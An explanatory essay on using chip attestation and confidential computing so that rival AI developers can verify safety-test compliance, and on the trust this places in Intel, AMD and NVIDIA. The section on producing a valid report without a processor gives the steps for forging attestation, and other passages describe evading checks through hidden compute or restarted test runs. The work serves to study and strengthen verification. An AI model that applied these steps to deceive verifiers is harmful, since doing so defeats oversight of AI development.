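# Hardware and cryptographic attestation between rival AI developers, and the trust it places in chip vendors

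## What a chip's signed report is meant to replace

In hardware attestation, a chip produces a signed statement of what hardware and software a machine is running. Cloud-computing customers use it to check that a rented server runs their program unaltered and that the server's owner cannot read their data. AI governance researchers want to use it to let AI developers, or the states behind them, show one another that they are keeping a safety agreement without handing over the models it covers. Zero-knowledge proofs are meant to achieve the same result through mathematics, without a special chip.

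Arms control has long required ways for each side to check the other. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, holds that restraint is rational only if each side has enough confidence that the other is constrained too. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that without a way to check, states can lose deals that both would have wanted, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Little of this checking exists yet between the United States and China. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but such a channel gives neither side evidence of what happens inside the other's laboratories. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, treat oversight-based, proof-based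 and infrastructure-based ways of supplying such evidence as complementary, and warn that the mechanisms vary in maturity.

### Two developers and an inspector

Suppose a US developer and a Chinese developer each promise to release only models that have passed a safety test they both agreed on. Neither will show the other its model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, because anyone with a copy can run the model, alter it or remove its safeguards. The developer that has to show it kept its promise is the prover, and the rival (or a body acting for it) that decides whether to accept the evidence is the verifier. Here each developer is both, since each wants proof from the other.

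The obvious solution is an intermediary whom both sides accept, who sees the weights, runs the test and reports whether the model passed. Harack and colleagues call this intermediary an assessor and sketch how the job might work. Both parties would inspect and monitor a data centre on neutral ground, and the assessor would send out one bit from it for each judgement, compliant or not.

Human inspectors had a key role in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, and Harack and colleagues expect them to have one in AI agreements as well. They worry little about inspectors who walk through a data centre, because the layout, hardware and cabling these visitors see are roughly what they are there to inspect. But an assessor with access to a model's weights, unlike a missile inspector, might carry off the model on a few disks, or remember enough about its design to help a competitor.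 No one can verifiably wipe a person's memory, as is possible with a computer's, so the proposed remedies are harsh. Harack and colleagues mention a ban on working for any state or important AI firm for some years and, at the extreme, years of living and working in an isolated facility, which they think unworkable in most cases.

Fear of leaks already shapes how AI companies treat outsiders. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported that the chief executives of both companies said they would welcome third-party evaluators inside their companies. Within a month, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both firms were seeking significant control over what such evaluators could publish because of concerns about trade secrets. According to a Russian-language summary of that story, *OpenAI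 и Anthropic скрывают риски ИИ*, the measures under consideration are having company staff monitor the evaluators and barring evaluators from working for several competing laboratories at once.

The same two firms also discussed testing each other's models directly, The Information reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. According to a summary by the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, each company would test the other's commercially released models through the ordinary programming interface, with no access to unreleased ones, and would agree not to keep the other's data. Both companies are American and can sue each other in American courts. A US and a Chinese developer have much less legal recourse against each other, and their promise concerns models before release, which those terms excluded.

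The assessor can also be bribed or coerced. A verdict that decides whether a flagship model may go on sale is worth a great deal of money, and because neither developer can see the work behind the one bit, a purchased "pass" looks just like an honest one. The assessor is also a citizen of some country, probably with relatives there, and a government that cares about the result may use that to pressure them.

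An honest assessor can also make mistakes, such as testing the wrong version of a model or mixing up two sets of results. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) lists these among the errors an automated scheme would prevent. The prover might also deliberately put the wrong version on the machine. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers having international inspectors sit beside a company's researchers during an evaluation, but notes that it is difficult to give the inspectors enough access to be sure the right model is being tested without creating a security risk.

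Harack and colleagues see a place for human assessors when automated checks are still immature or give ambiguous results. A chip that issues signed reports can do the mechanical part of an assessor's job, which is to receive the weights, run a specified test, report the result, and retain nothing else. It cannot judge whether an odd result points to a problem.

### The parts of a signed report

A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, commonly 256 bits, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing a single number in a model's weights gives a completely different hash. If the hash function is sound, nobody should be able to construct two files that share a hash, so a hash can identify a file without containing it.

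A *commitment* uses this to fix a model or dataset without revealing it. The US developer might publish

c = H(w ‖ r)

where H is the hash function, w the weights, r a long random string, and ‖ means joining the two end to end. The developer cannot later pretend that it had committed to some other model w′, because it would need to find an r′ for which H(w′ ‖ r′) also equals c. The random string prevents guessing. Without it, a rival who suspected that the secret file was a copy of some known model could hash that model and compare.

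A *digital signature* shows who issued a message. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature from the message's hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed that exact message, but not that the message is true.

A public key does not itself prove where it is held. The Chinese developer needs a reason to think that the key sits inside a genuine chip and not in a program on somebody's laptop. A *certificate chain* provides that reason through a series of signatures linking the chip's key to a root key of the *vendor*, the firm that designs the chip and certifies its keys. Without the chain, as Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, the signature shows only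 that some key signed the hash.

The chip contains a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a part of the processor that isolates code and data from the machine's operator. In a common design, the processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips, so an administrator who reads the memory finds only ciphertext. Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX had little memory and needed purpose-built software. Newer processors from AMD and Intel support a *confidential virtual machine*, a whole virtual computer that runs inside a TEE with its memory encrypted so that the host can't read it. This makes it far easier to run ordinary software in a TEE. Large AI models also need graphics processors, and NVIDIA's H100 has a confidential mode with its own chain of certificates. Using TEEs and attestation reports together to protect data during processing is called *confidential computing*.

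When a confidential virtual machine starts, the hardware records a hash of the software it loads, called the *measurement*. The *attestation report* combines the measurement with details of the hardware and firmware, and the chip signs it with a key held inside the chip. The report can also carry extra data, such as the hash of a model and its test score. *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* (Bursell, 2025) explains that customers ask for a trusted execution environment (TEE) because they distrust the machine's operator, and an operator who might tamper with a program might also lie about running it in a TEE. The chip's signature therefore replaces the operator's word as evidence that the program is running in one.

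"Attestation" also has a looser sense, which can confuse readers comparing documents. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* uses the word for technical assurances about an AI model's performance, fairness or robustness. A chip's key can sign a test score, but the score is only as reliable as the test program that computed it.

The verifier has to trust the *trusted computing base*, which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the attestation report to be true. It is large and includes software that the two developers may have written themselves. Within it, the *root of trust* is the component and key that every later check assumes to be trustworthy. A careful verifier might find a flaw elsewhere in the trusted computing base, but if the root of trust is untrustworthy, every check that relies on it will still pass.

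A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a computation was done correctly, without relying on the chip or revealing anything else about the secret inputs. The US developer could commit to its weights and then prove that the committed model scores above the agreed threshold on a given test. The Chinese developer would check the proof on its own computer. The main obstacle is the amount of computation such proofs require for large models.

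### Secrecy, truth and completeness

A scheme for the two developers has to protect the prover's secrets, assure the verifier that the prover's claims are true, and assure the verifier that the prover declared all relevant computation (completeness). People who praise or dismiss attestation often consider only one of these requirements.

Secrecy means that the verifier learns the result and nothing more about the model. The verifier may also need to keep test questions secret, because a prover that knows the exact questions in advance can train a model to pass them. The two developers might therefore agree on a method and a threshold while some of the questions stay hidden from the prover. The protected hardware would then have to keep each developer's data from the other.

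Truth means that the result is what it is claimed to be. Gloria Z splits this into accuracy (the declared model ran on the declared inputs) and adherence to policy (what ran satisfies the rule). A report can be accurate even when the policy isn't met. For example, it may accurately state that the model passed a program called "safety test" when that program has a bug that passes everything. A measurement only identifies the software, so someone still has to read the software to find the bug.

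Keeping the weights secret and ensuring that the test result is true are also separate problems. An attacker who breaks the memory encryption may copy the weights while the test result stays correct, and one who steals a signing key can forge results even if the weights have stayed secret. So a verifier may have good reason to reject a scheme that protects the weights well enough to satisfy the prover.

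Completeness is the hardest to get. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines it for large-scale AI as having no undeclared large computing clusters and no undeclared large uses of the known ones. The promise in the two-developer case is narrower, since it concerns releases, but omissions are a similar problem. The rival can't learn anything about an untested model B from a true report that model A passed. If the developers published their weights, anyone could hash the download and compare it with the model on the report. Because both keep their weights private and sell access over a network, the rival needs separate evidence that the model answering customers is the one that passed.

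According to Harack and colleagues, the general problem is that a developer can show that it has something by producing it, but showing that it has nothing else requires evidence about everywhere the thing might be. Their partial solution is to base verification on declarations and look independently for omissions. It also relies on computing power being finite, so the more of it a developer has accounted for, the less remains for hidden work.

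Even a small amount of unmonitored computing can matter. Gloria Z observes that the operator of an attested machine could start a second, unmonitored confidential virtual machine beside the first, which would not detect it. Her rough calculation assumes that 1% of capacity is diverted in a data centre of 10,000 graphics processors, each performing 10^15 operations per second. At 10^17 operations per second, the diverted capacity would reach 10^24 operations in a little under four months, and every attestation report issued in that time could be true. That total is the strict threshold in a treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

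### Who is left to trust

Without an intermediary, the two developers must still trust some other people and firms. Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that lets a model's owner and an auditor run a test without showing each other their data. They state that both parties have to trust the vendor of the protected hardware, which in their case was Amazon's cloud division. The table shows how removing the intermediary changes whom the two developers must trust. The *holder* is whoever has physical possession and administrative control of the machine.

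| What has to go right | Trusted party with a human intermediary | Trusted party with an attestation report |
|---|---|---|
| The weights stay secret | The intermediary | The vendor, for a TEE that withstands the holder |
| The agreed test runs on the right model | The intermediary | The vendor, and whoever wrote and reviewed the test software |
| The reported result is genuine | The intermediary | The vendor, as keeper of the root key |
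| The test is a good one | Both developers | Both developers |
| No model skips the test | The prover, subject to outside checks | The prover, subject to outside checks |

The bottom two rows do not change, and attestation alone gives no reason to expect them to. In the upper three, one name replaces another. Gloria Z writes that where outsiders cannot audit the hardware, the scheme has "only shifted trust to the hardware vendors". Anyone who has a chip's key, or the power to certify a new one, can in principle produce valid reports for any measurement without possessing the chip.

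Replacing a human intermediary with a chip vendor still has some advantages. A vendor has a business to lose, doesn't need to see the weights, and won't load the wrong file because it is tired. But a corrupt intermediary compromises only the tests that person ran, while a corrupt vendor could compromise the reports from every chip whose certificates trace back to its root key. A vendor also answers to its home government, so if the US developer proves its compliance on American-designed processors, the Chinese developer is relying on a company under its rival's jurisdiction.

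## Checking an attestation report and naming who is trusted at each step

Suppose the US developer has run the agreed safety test on a server with an Intel or AMD processor and an NVIDIA accelerator, the chip that does most of an AI model's arithmetic. It then sends the Chinese developer an attestation report containing a passing score. Before believing the score, the Chinese developer has to make about nine checks on the report, and several of them require it to trust a different company.

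*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, written by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, defines the roles in such a check. The machine being checked is the *attester*. An *endorser*, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the machine's ability to measure and sign correctly. A *reference value provider* supplies the hashes that an acceptable machine should report. One company can fill several of these roles, as Intel does.

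Birkholz and colleagues also separate appraising the evidence from acting on the result, because a company may hand the appraisal to someone else. In their "passport model", the US developer would send its evidence to an appraisal service and show the Chinese developer the signed result. Intel, Microsoft and Google all run such services. A developer that reads only the result must also trust the company that appraised the evidence, so two rivals should each appraise the raw evidence themselves.

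| What the verifier checks | Who vouches for it | What a false answer would allow | Vendor's online service |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report answers a fresh challenge | The processor | Reuse of an old report after a change of software | None |
| The processor is genuine | Intel or AMD | A report written on an ordinary computer | Certificates, which the verifier can store |
| The firmware is up to date | Intel or AMD | Use of a chip with a known security hole | Intel's version data or AMD's certificate |
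| The certificates are still valid | Intel or AMD | Use of a key after its theft has come to light | Revocation lists, which need regular refreshing |
| Debugging and migration are off | The processor's firmware | Reading or editing the test while it runs | None |
| The software hashes match reference values | Whoever built each piece of software | A different test program or a doctored operating system | None, if the verifier has the values |
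| The encrypted session ends inside the measured machine | The processor and the measured software | An honest machine's report presented by another machine | None |
| The accelerator is genuine and in confidential mode | NVIDIA | A fake accelerator, or one open to inspection | NVIDIA's attestation service, in the set-up described below |
| The accelerator's driver is the expected one | The processor's measurements | Interference with data on its way to the accelerator | None |

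### From the challenge to the encrypted session

The Chinese developer begins by sending a *nonce*, a random number chosen for this occasion. The report must contain this number. Nobody could have known it beforehand, so the report must have been signed after the developer sent it.

The software hashes come from a *measured boot*, in which each program hashes the next one before handing over control. In the example that Birkholz and colleagues give, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the core of the operating system. The chip keeps the results in registers that software can extend but not overwrite:

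R_new = H(R_old ‖ m)

Here m is the hash of the next program and H is the hash function. The final value depends on every program loaded and on their order. A malicious program can add more hashes, but it can't remove the one its predecessor recorded. The first program has no predecessor, so somebody outside the machine has to vouch for it.

An Intel machine uses several keys to sign the report. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a study by the Greek security firm CENSUS, traced the sequence for TDX, Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines. The virtual machine requests a report of its measurements from the processor and may add 64 bytes of its own, including the nonce. Only software on the same machine can check this report, so a small Intel program outside the virtual machine, the *quoting enclave*, turns it into one that outsiders can check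 and signs it with an *attestation key*. The Platform Certification Key (PCK) signs the attestation key, and Intel's certificates authenticate the PCK. The Chinese developer starts from its own copy of Intel's root certificate and verifies each signature down to the report.

SEV-SNP, AMD's counterpart to TDX, has a shorter chain. A security processor inside the chip signs the report directly with a Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), an intermediate AMD key certifies the VCEK and a root key certifies the intermediate one.

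A genuine chip may still run firmware with a vulnerability that lets an attacker falsify measurements. Intel publishes the status of each firmware version, and the verifier checks the version in the report against that data. AMD builds the version into the signing key. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) explains that the chip derives this key, the VCEK, from a secret unique to the chip and from its firmware's version numbers. The chip can compute keys only for its current and earlier versions, so an unpatched chip can't sign as a patched one. The key's certificate lists the same version numbers, and IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service* points out that these are in effect the verifier's reference values for firmware.

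The holder can make a patched AMD chip sign with an older version's key. AMD permits this so that customers have time to fetch new certificates before switching to the new key. The Chinese developer should still refuse such a report, because it can't tell from the report whether the chip is patched.

Vendors publish revocation lists of certificates they have withdrawn. These lists identify a certificate by its serial number, and AMD gives every VCEK certificate the serial number zero. AMD can therefore use its list to withdraw an intermediate key, and with it a whole product line, but not a single chip. If someone extracts the key from one AMD processor, the two developers will have to ban that processor themselves, using the hardware ID in its certificate.

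Some settings in the report deserve as much attention as the signatures. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* lists flags that show whether the virtual machine permits debugging and whether it may have a migration agent, which can move it to another machine. AMD's firmware includes debugging commands that decrypt and encrypt a virtual machine's memory for the host, so with debugging on, the US developer could change the test's result before the chip signed it. The holder can also switch off signing, and an AMD report then has zeroes where the signature should be. Poorly written checking software might treat the missing signature as a harmless error.

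Finding trustworthy reference values takes much longer than comparing the software hashes with them, because the values come from several places. Intel supplies the value for the TDX module, its software that keeps the virtual machine separate from the host. A cloud company normally supplies the virtual firmware, the first program to run inside the virtual machine. The two developers can compile the operating system and the test program and compute those hashes themselves.

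An engineer who works on confidential computing at Google complains in *Innovate privately on trusted technologies and weep* that appraisal services check much less than customers may assume. By that account, Intel's service confirmed that a report was genuine and came from a machine with acceptable firmware, but did not check the virtual machine's own measurements. Microsoft's service repeated the measurements for the customer to compare. Google, Microsoft and Amazon each control the virtual firmware on their clouds, though Amazon publishes its firmware with a reproducible build, so anyone can compile the source code and get the same hash. Microsoft once let some customers bring their own firmware, but too few wanted to maintain it. Rival developers with their own server can instead agree on open-source firmware and each compile it.

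*Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, argues that if a state can force a cloud company to install a compromised build, a hash that nobody can connect to an audit is worthless as assurance. It recommends public logs of deployed software and audits that many customers can share. A public log stops an operator from quietly installing a special version and hiding it later, though it doesn't guarantee that anyone has read the code.

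A report with all the right values may still come from a different machine than the one at the other end of the connection. In the CENSUS set-up, the virtual machine creates a new key pair and a certificate when the challenge arrives. It puts a hash of the certificate into the report beside the nonce and uses the certificate for the encrypted connection. The client checks that the hash in the report matches the certificate on the connection. Whoever reads the client's messages must therefore have the private key that the measured software created. The match doesn't show which building the machine is in, and it offers no protection once someone has physically extracted the chip's signing key.

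### Adding the accelerator

The processor's report doesn't identify the accelerator, which has its own keys and memory. Birkholz and colleagues call such a machine a *composite device*, in which each part produces its own evidence and a lead part passes it on. The confidential virtual machine is the lead part here. It obtains a signed report on the accelerator's firmware and fuses. NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) turns the report into a signed token, which the client compares with a policy.

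In the CENSUS design, the virtual machine chooses the nonce for the accelerator's report. It also checks that the accelerator's confidential mode is on and its development mode is off. The Chinese developer therefore learns about the accelerator through software that the US developer is running, and has to verify that software first. A more cautious design would have the Chinese developer choose both nonces.

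NVIDIA's report also leaves out the driver, the program on the processor that operates the accelerator. CENSUS warns that a malicious driver could tamper with the setup of the encrypted channel between the two chips. The processor's measurements therefore have to cover the driver, for example through a hash of the whole disk image that contains it.

The verifier needs a rule for what to do when a check fails. The Trusted Computing Group observes that one wrong signal can cause hardware worth millions of dollars to be condemned. Between rivals, a wrong signal could also look like cheating. Some failures have ordinary causes, such as mismatched clocks or an outage at a vendor's service that stops a check halfway. AMD backdates its certificates by a day because customers' clocks sometimes disagree with its own. The two developers would do well to agree beforehand to repeat the check after a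 first failure, and on how many repeats to allow.

### Where the keys come from and who keeps a copy

CENSUS describes two secrets that Intel fuses into each processor during manufacture, both encrypted with a wrapping key shared by all processors of the same microarchitecture. Intel keeps the first, the Root Provisioning Key, in a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device for storing keys). In a support article last reviewed in July 2024, Intel says that it generates the second, the Root Seal Key, at random, burns it into the fuses and then removes all traces of it from its systems. Intel was responding to a complaint that outsiders cannot validate this, but the article does not give them a way to do so.

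The attestation key derives from the Root Seal Key, so if Intel did delete its copy of the Root Seal Key, it can't recompute a particular machine's attestation key. Intel issues PCK certificates without receiving a public key from the machine, whereas normally someone who wants a certificate generates a key pair and sends the public key to be certified. CENSUS concludes that Intel can derive the PCK's private key as well as its public key.

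Intel's own documentation supports this for servers with several processors. As Intel explains in its guide to such servers, the processors generate shared *platform keys* at random when someone assembles the machine, and send them to Intel in encrypted form. Intel checks that every processor is genuine, then uses the platform keys to work out the public half of the PCK, which it certifies. In elliptic-curve cryptography, the kind used here, the public key is

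Q = dG

where d is the private key and G a point on the curve that everybody knows. Someone who works out Q from the machine's secrets would ordinarily compute d first. The Intel guide describes the private key as generated on the machine, while CENSUS in one place calls it accessible only to Intel. Most likely both the machine and Intel can compute it.

AMD's published specifications suggest a similar arrangement. AMD creates a VCEK certificate when a customer asks for it, and lets customers fetch certificates for firmware it hasn't released yet. On Milan processors, the permitted version numbers give 128³ × 256, or about 537 million, combinations per chip. AMD is unlikely to have calculated that many keys for each chip in the factory. Its key service probably derives them on request from a stored secret, which would also yield the private keys.

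For cloud companies, AMD offers an alternative, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), which it says it derives from a seed its own service maintains. According to AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023), each VLEK is tied to a cloud company and a firmware version. The certificate contains the company's ID but no hardware ID, so the verifier can't use it to tell one of the company's machines from another. The host can force a virtual machine to use the VLEK. Rival developers should insist on the VCEK if they care which machine ran the test.

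According to Gloria Z., NVIDIA also generates and fuses keys for its accelerators. CENSUS counted 44 keys that protect traffic between the processor and the accelerator, but these don't establish the accelerator's identity. Anyone setting up a scheme should ask NVIDIA to state in writing how it makes the identity key and whether it keeps a copy.

How a vendor certifies its keys also determines when a server must contact the vendor. An Intel server with several processors has to register when it is new, after a security update that raises its firmware's security version, and after a reset that erases its platform keys. Until Intel accepts the registration, the protected environment works but can't prove anything to an outsider. Intel could therefore keep a new or newly patched server out of the scheme by declining to register it. Once the server has its certificates, a local cache can supply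 them.

AMD's arrangement needs less contact because the developers can download its certificates in advance. The VCEK certificates last seven years and the root certificates 25. The download request contains the chip's hardware ID, so AMD may be able to infer which machines somebody is checking. Any vendor's revocation lists are harder to use offline, because an old copy won't include recently revoked keys.

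### Producing a valid report without a processor

Suppose a forger has the private half of one PCK, or can get Intel's certificate authority to certify a PCK for a processor that doesn't exist. The forger could then do the following on a laptop:

1. Generate an attestation key and sign it with the PCK.
2. Wait for the Chinese developer's nonce and create a certificate for the encrypted session.
3. Write a report containing the nonce, the hash of that certificate, an up-to-date firmware version and the expected software hashes.
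4. Sign the report with the attestation key.

The forged report passes every check of the processor. The forger knows the expected hashes because the two developers have agreed on them. The certificates lead correctly to Intel's root, and no revocation list includes them. The nonce is fresh, and the session ends on the laptop, which holds the matching certificate. In the CENSUS design, the accelerator's token also does little to stop the forger. The server chooses the token's nonce, so the forger could obtain a real token from any H100 running in confidential mode.

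CENSUS draws the same conclusion about Intel itself, which could alter a report and re-sign it without breaking the certificate chain. It calls this malicious and unlikely. Anyone who controls AMD's intermediate key could forge an AMD report in the same way, even if AMD had retained none of its chips' secrets.

The two developers can reduce the risk of a vendor certifying an invented processor. Birkholz and colleagues describe verifiers that store the key of each approved machine, whereas most would accept any machine the manufacturer vouches for. If the developers recorded these keys while installing the servers together, their verifiers would reject a certificate for an invented processor. The recorded keys wouldn't stop a vendor that can compute a real machine's private key, as Intel apparently can with the PCK.

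On Intel servers, the developers might do better to record the attestation key. A forger would then need a secret that, if Intel's description is right, exists only in the processor's fuses. The developers would have to record the new key whenever an update changed it, and they would still have to trust Intel's claim that it deleted its copy of the secret.

### What CENSUS could confirm in a commercial cloud

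CENSUS ran its tests in early 2025 on Google's cloud machines that Google had opened to selected customers before general release. Each machine combined Intel processors with NVIDIA's H100 accelerator. The processor's certificate chain and signatures passed verification both by hand and through Intel's appraisal service, and the accelerator's report also passed. Intel's combined check of processor and accelerator didn't work on Google's cloud, so CENSUS linked the two by hand.

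CENSUS had some success in deriving hashes from source code. It packed the core of an Ubuntu operating system and its start-up settings into one file and calculated the hash that file should produce. The value in RTMR1, one of the boot registers, matched exactly. CENSUS also rebuilt Intel's quoting enclave, the program that signs the reports, from the published source and obtained the same hash as Intel's signed copy. Someone who distrusts Intel can therefore read the source and confirm that the signed copy matches it.

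The virtual firmware was less open because Google did not supply its source code, only a tool that let CENSUS reproduce its measurement. A matching measurement showed that the machine was running Google's firmware, but not what that firmware did. CENSUS did not try to predict the value of another boot register, RTMR0, which varies with events during start-up.

A more serious gap concerned the TDX module, which isolates the virtual machine from the host. Intel offered no way at the time to rebuild the module and compare hashes, so CENSUS could not independently check its measurement. The field for the module's signer was empty, which Intel told CENSUS to expect when Intel itself is the signer.

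CENSUS also found a bug in Intel's appraisal service and reported it to the company. CENSUS advises customers to compare the service's token with the original report, because otherwise they are trusting the service instead of the hardware. That is good advice for rivals too, although they could avoid the service by using the manual route CENSUS tested.

Such a machine may be hard to keep both up to date and working. A newer NVIDIA driver than the one in the deployment guide crashed the virtual machine's operating system. If a verifier demands the latest version of everything, the server could be unable to run the test. The H100's driver and firmware at that time also did not support protected transfers between accelerators, which a large model spread over many chips would need.

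The study covers one cloud, one generation of hardware and no AMD processors, and some of its findings may be out of date. AMD now lists a Trusted I/O feature for its EPYC 9005 processors that lets attached devices authenticate themselves and attest to their configuration. This should make the link to an accelerator easier to check. Two developers with their own server could replace Google's firmware with a version that both had compiled. They would still need Intel to make the TDX module reproducible, and NVIDIA to do the same for the firmware whose hashes its accelerator signs.

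## Running a compliance test inside protected hardware

A genuine machine with the right hashes is useful to the two developers only if the hashed software runs a fair test. The software has to take in a secret model and secret questions and produce a verdict without revealing either secret to the other side. Testing a model through its owner's API doesn't keep the questions secret, because the owner can read them. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that the questions can then end up in later training data even if the owner has promised not to log them.

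### From source code to signed verdict

Trask and colleagues and Schnabl and colleagues describe similar procedures. With the US developer as prover, the test would go roughly like this:

1. Both developers read the source code of the test program and of the operating system under it. Each compiles the code and notes the hashes that the machine should report.
2. One of them starts the machine. The confidential virtual machine creates a new key pair, and the processor signs a report containing the software's measurement and the public key.
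3. Each developer checks this report for itself, with its own nonce.
4. The US developer encrypts its weights, then encrypts the key to them with the virtual machine's public key. The Chinese developer does the same with its questions.
5. The test program decrypts both files and checks that the weights match the commitment the US developer published earlier. It puts the questions to the model in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which the model's code can't reach the network or alter the test.
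6. The program scores the answers, compares the score with the agreed threshold and requests a second signed report, which carries the verdict.
7. The virtual machine shuts down, and the keys to its memory disappear.

The second report has to tie the verdict to this model and these questions. The program could put the following value into the report's field for extra data:

d = H(c ‖ q ‖ v ‖ n)

Here c is the commitment to the weights, q a hash of the questions, v the verdict and n the nonce. Either developer can recompute d from these four values and check that it matches. Because d includes q, the Chinese developer can't claim afterwards that it asked different questions.

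Neither side hands over a key until it has accepted the first report. Gloria Z warns against designs that load the weights before checking the machine, since they leave sensitive data on an unverified machine until the check is done.

The Chinese developer can also use its key to limit the number of attempts, because a restarted virtual machine has a new key pair and can't read the questions until the developer releases the key to them again. Language models answer with some randomness, so a borderline model may fail one day and pass the next. If it has a 10% chance of passing each time, ten attempts give it a 65% chance of at least one pass. According to Trask and colleagues, the host's one special power is that it can switch the machine off. A prover that expected to fail might do this, so the developers should count interrupted runs as attempts too.

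The US developer might fear that secret test questions could extract more than a verdict. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the tests output only a pass or fail, and that they run the model without reading individual weights. A model with 8 billion parameters at four bits each contains 32 billion bits, so a thousand one-bit verdicts would reveal almost nothing of it. But a single verdict can still answer a specific question, such as whether the model has learned about an unannounced product. The developers would therefore need to limit the topics of the tests as well as their number.

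### What the inspector still has to do

The machine does the mechanical work that made a human inspector dangerous to the prover. People still have to choose the test, read the code and judge the result.

Choosing the test is partly a policy question. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a rule such as "scores below Y" may not capture the harm the agreement is meant to prevent. Keeping the questions secret also creates a fairness problem, because the US developer can't object to questions it hasn't seen. One possible remedy is for each side to contribute a sealed pool of questions, from which the test program draws at random.

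Judging the result is harder to automate than the procedure above suggests. When the evaluation non-profit AVERI tested a Google model in protected hardware in 2026, its own staff evaluated the answers, so the answers had to leave the machine. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* also reports that Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

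That was acceptable to Google and AVERI, but it would be a problem for rivals. The Chinese developer's staff would collect a large number of answers from an unreleased American model, which they could use to train an imitation. They could also call a harmless answer dangerous, and the US developer would have no way to check. Automatic scoring inside the virtual machine avoids both problems, if both sides can accept the scoring program's mistakes. They might also keep a sealed copy of the answers and open it only in a dispute.

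### Three trials

| Trial | Model | Questions | Protected hardware | Real secrets involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, 2024 | GPT-2 | 5 rows of a biology dataset | AMD processor and NVIDIA H100, Microsoft's cloud | None |
| Schnabl and colleagues, 2025 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 500 for each of three benchmarks | Processor only, Amazon's cloud | None |
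| Google, AVERI and MLCommons, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Unreleased safety prompts | Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100, Google's cloud | Weights and prompts |

The 2024 pilot tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation that neither fully saw. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how a researcher wrote the test code using fake versions of the model and data, and how both organisations then reviewed and approved the code. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's own model. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files into the machine, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the total, and people spent the rest reaching agreement. Agreement was easy because the test had only five rows and neither side had secrets to lose,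 so 28 minutes is a poor guide to how long rivals would need.

Schnabl and colleagues give the most useful measurements of cost and quality. Amazon's enclaves couldn't use a graphics processor, so the team ran Llama 3.1 on four processor cores and compressed its weights to four bits each. The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor. Its summaries were also worse, but its share of toxic answers was about the same (2.4% compared with 2.6%).

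The protected version produced 1.84 tokens (fragments of words) per second and the graphics processor 202. At those speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the graphics processor. The paper's summary gives the enclave's cost as 21.7 times that of the graphics processor, but this seems to be a slip. In the paper's price table, 21.7 is the ratio for an ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave costs $5.80 per 100,000 tokens and the graphics processor $0.12, a ratio of about 48. Switching from a graphics processor to an ordinary one multiplies the cost by 21.7, and adding the enclave roughly doubles it again. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on protected graphics processors to reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold.

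Compression also limits what the verdict proves. In the design, a protected machine first compresses the model and signs a statement linking the hash of the original to the hash of the smaller version. The statement shows where the smaller model came from but not that the two behave alike, and the scores above suggest that they sometimes don't. If the US developer releases the full model, the Chinese developer should insist on a test of the full model.

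The 2026 trial was the first in which both sides had something valuable to protect. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced it in August, together with a similar test by Singapore's AI Safety Institute. AVERI's prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, and no model had ever processed them. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Google calls the model "frontier class", which is an overstatement for a small, cheap model released in 2025. Google hasn't published the model's size, but the accelerator had 80 gigabytes of memory, enough for 40 billion parameters at two bytes each. The largest models need many accelerators working together, and Trask and colleagues leave that for future work.

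*Double Blind Evals* contains no scores, so the trial is evidence about the method, not about Gemini's safety. The shortcomings the paper lists are more relevant to rivals. Google's engineers couldn't rewrite the model to use only open-source components, so AVERI had to accept some code it couldn't inspect. Nobody outside Google could reproduce the operating system's exact builds. Google's own services both signed and verified the attestation report.

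Trask and colleagues say the security of such a machine depends on the cloud company and the chip manufacturer not colluding. In this trial, Google was both the cloud company and the developer under test, and it also ran the appraisal. It could in principle have vouched, without Intel's help, for a machine that let it read AVERI's questions. The set-up therefore protected Google's weights better than AVERI's prompts. A US developer could not expect a Chinese rival to accept this arrangement, but the method doesn't require one company to fill all three roles.

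### What private AI services leave unmeasured

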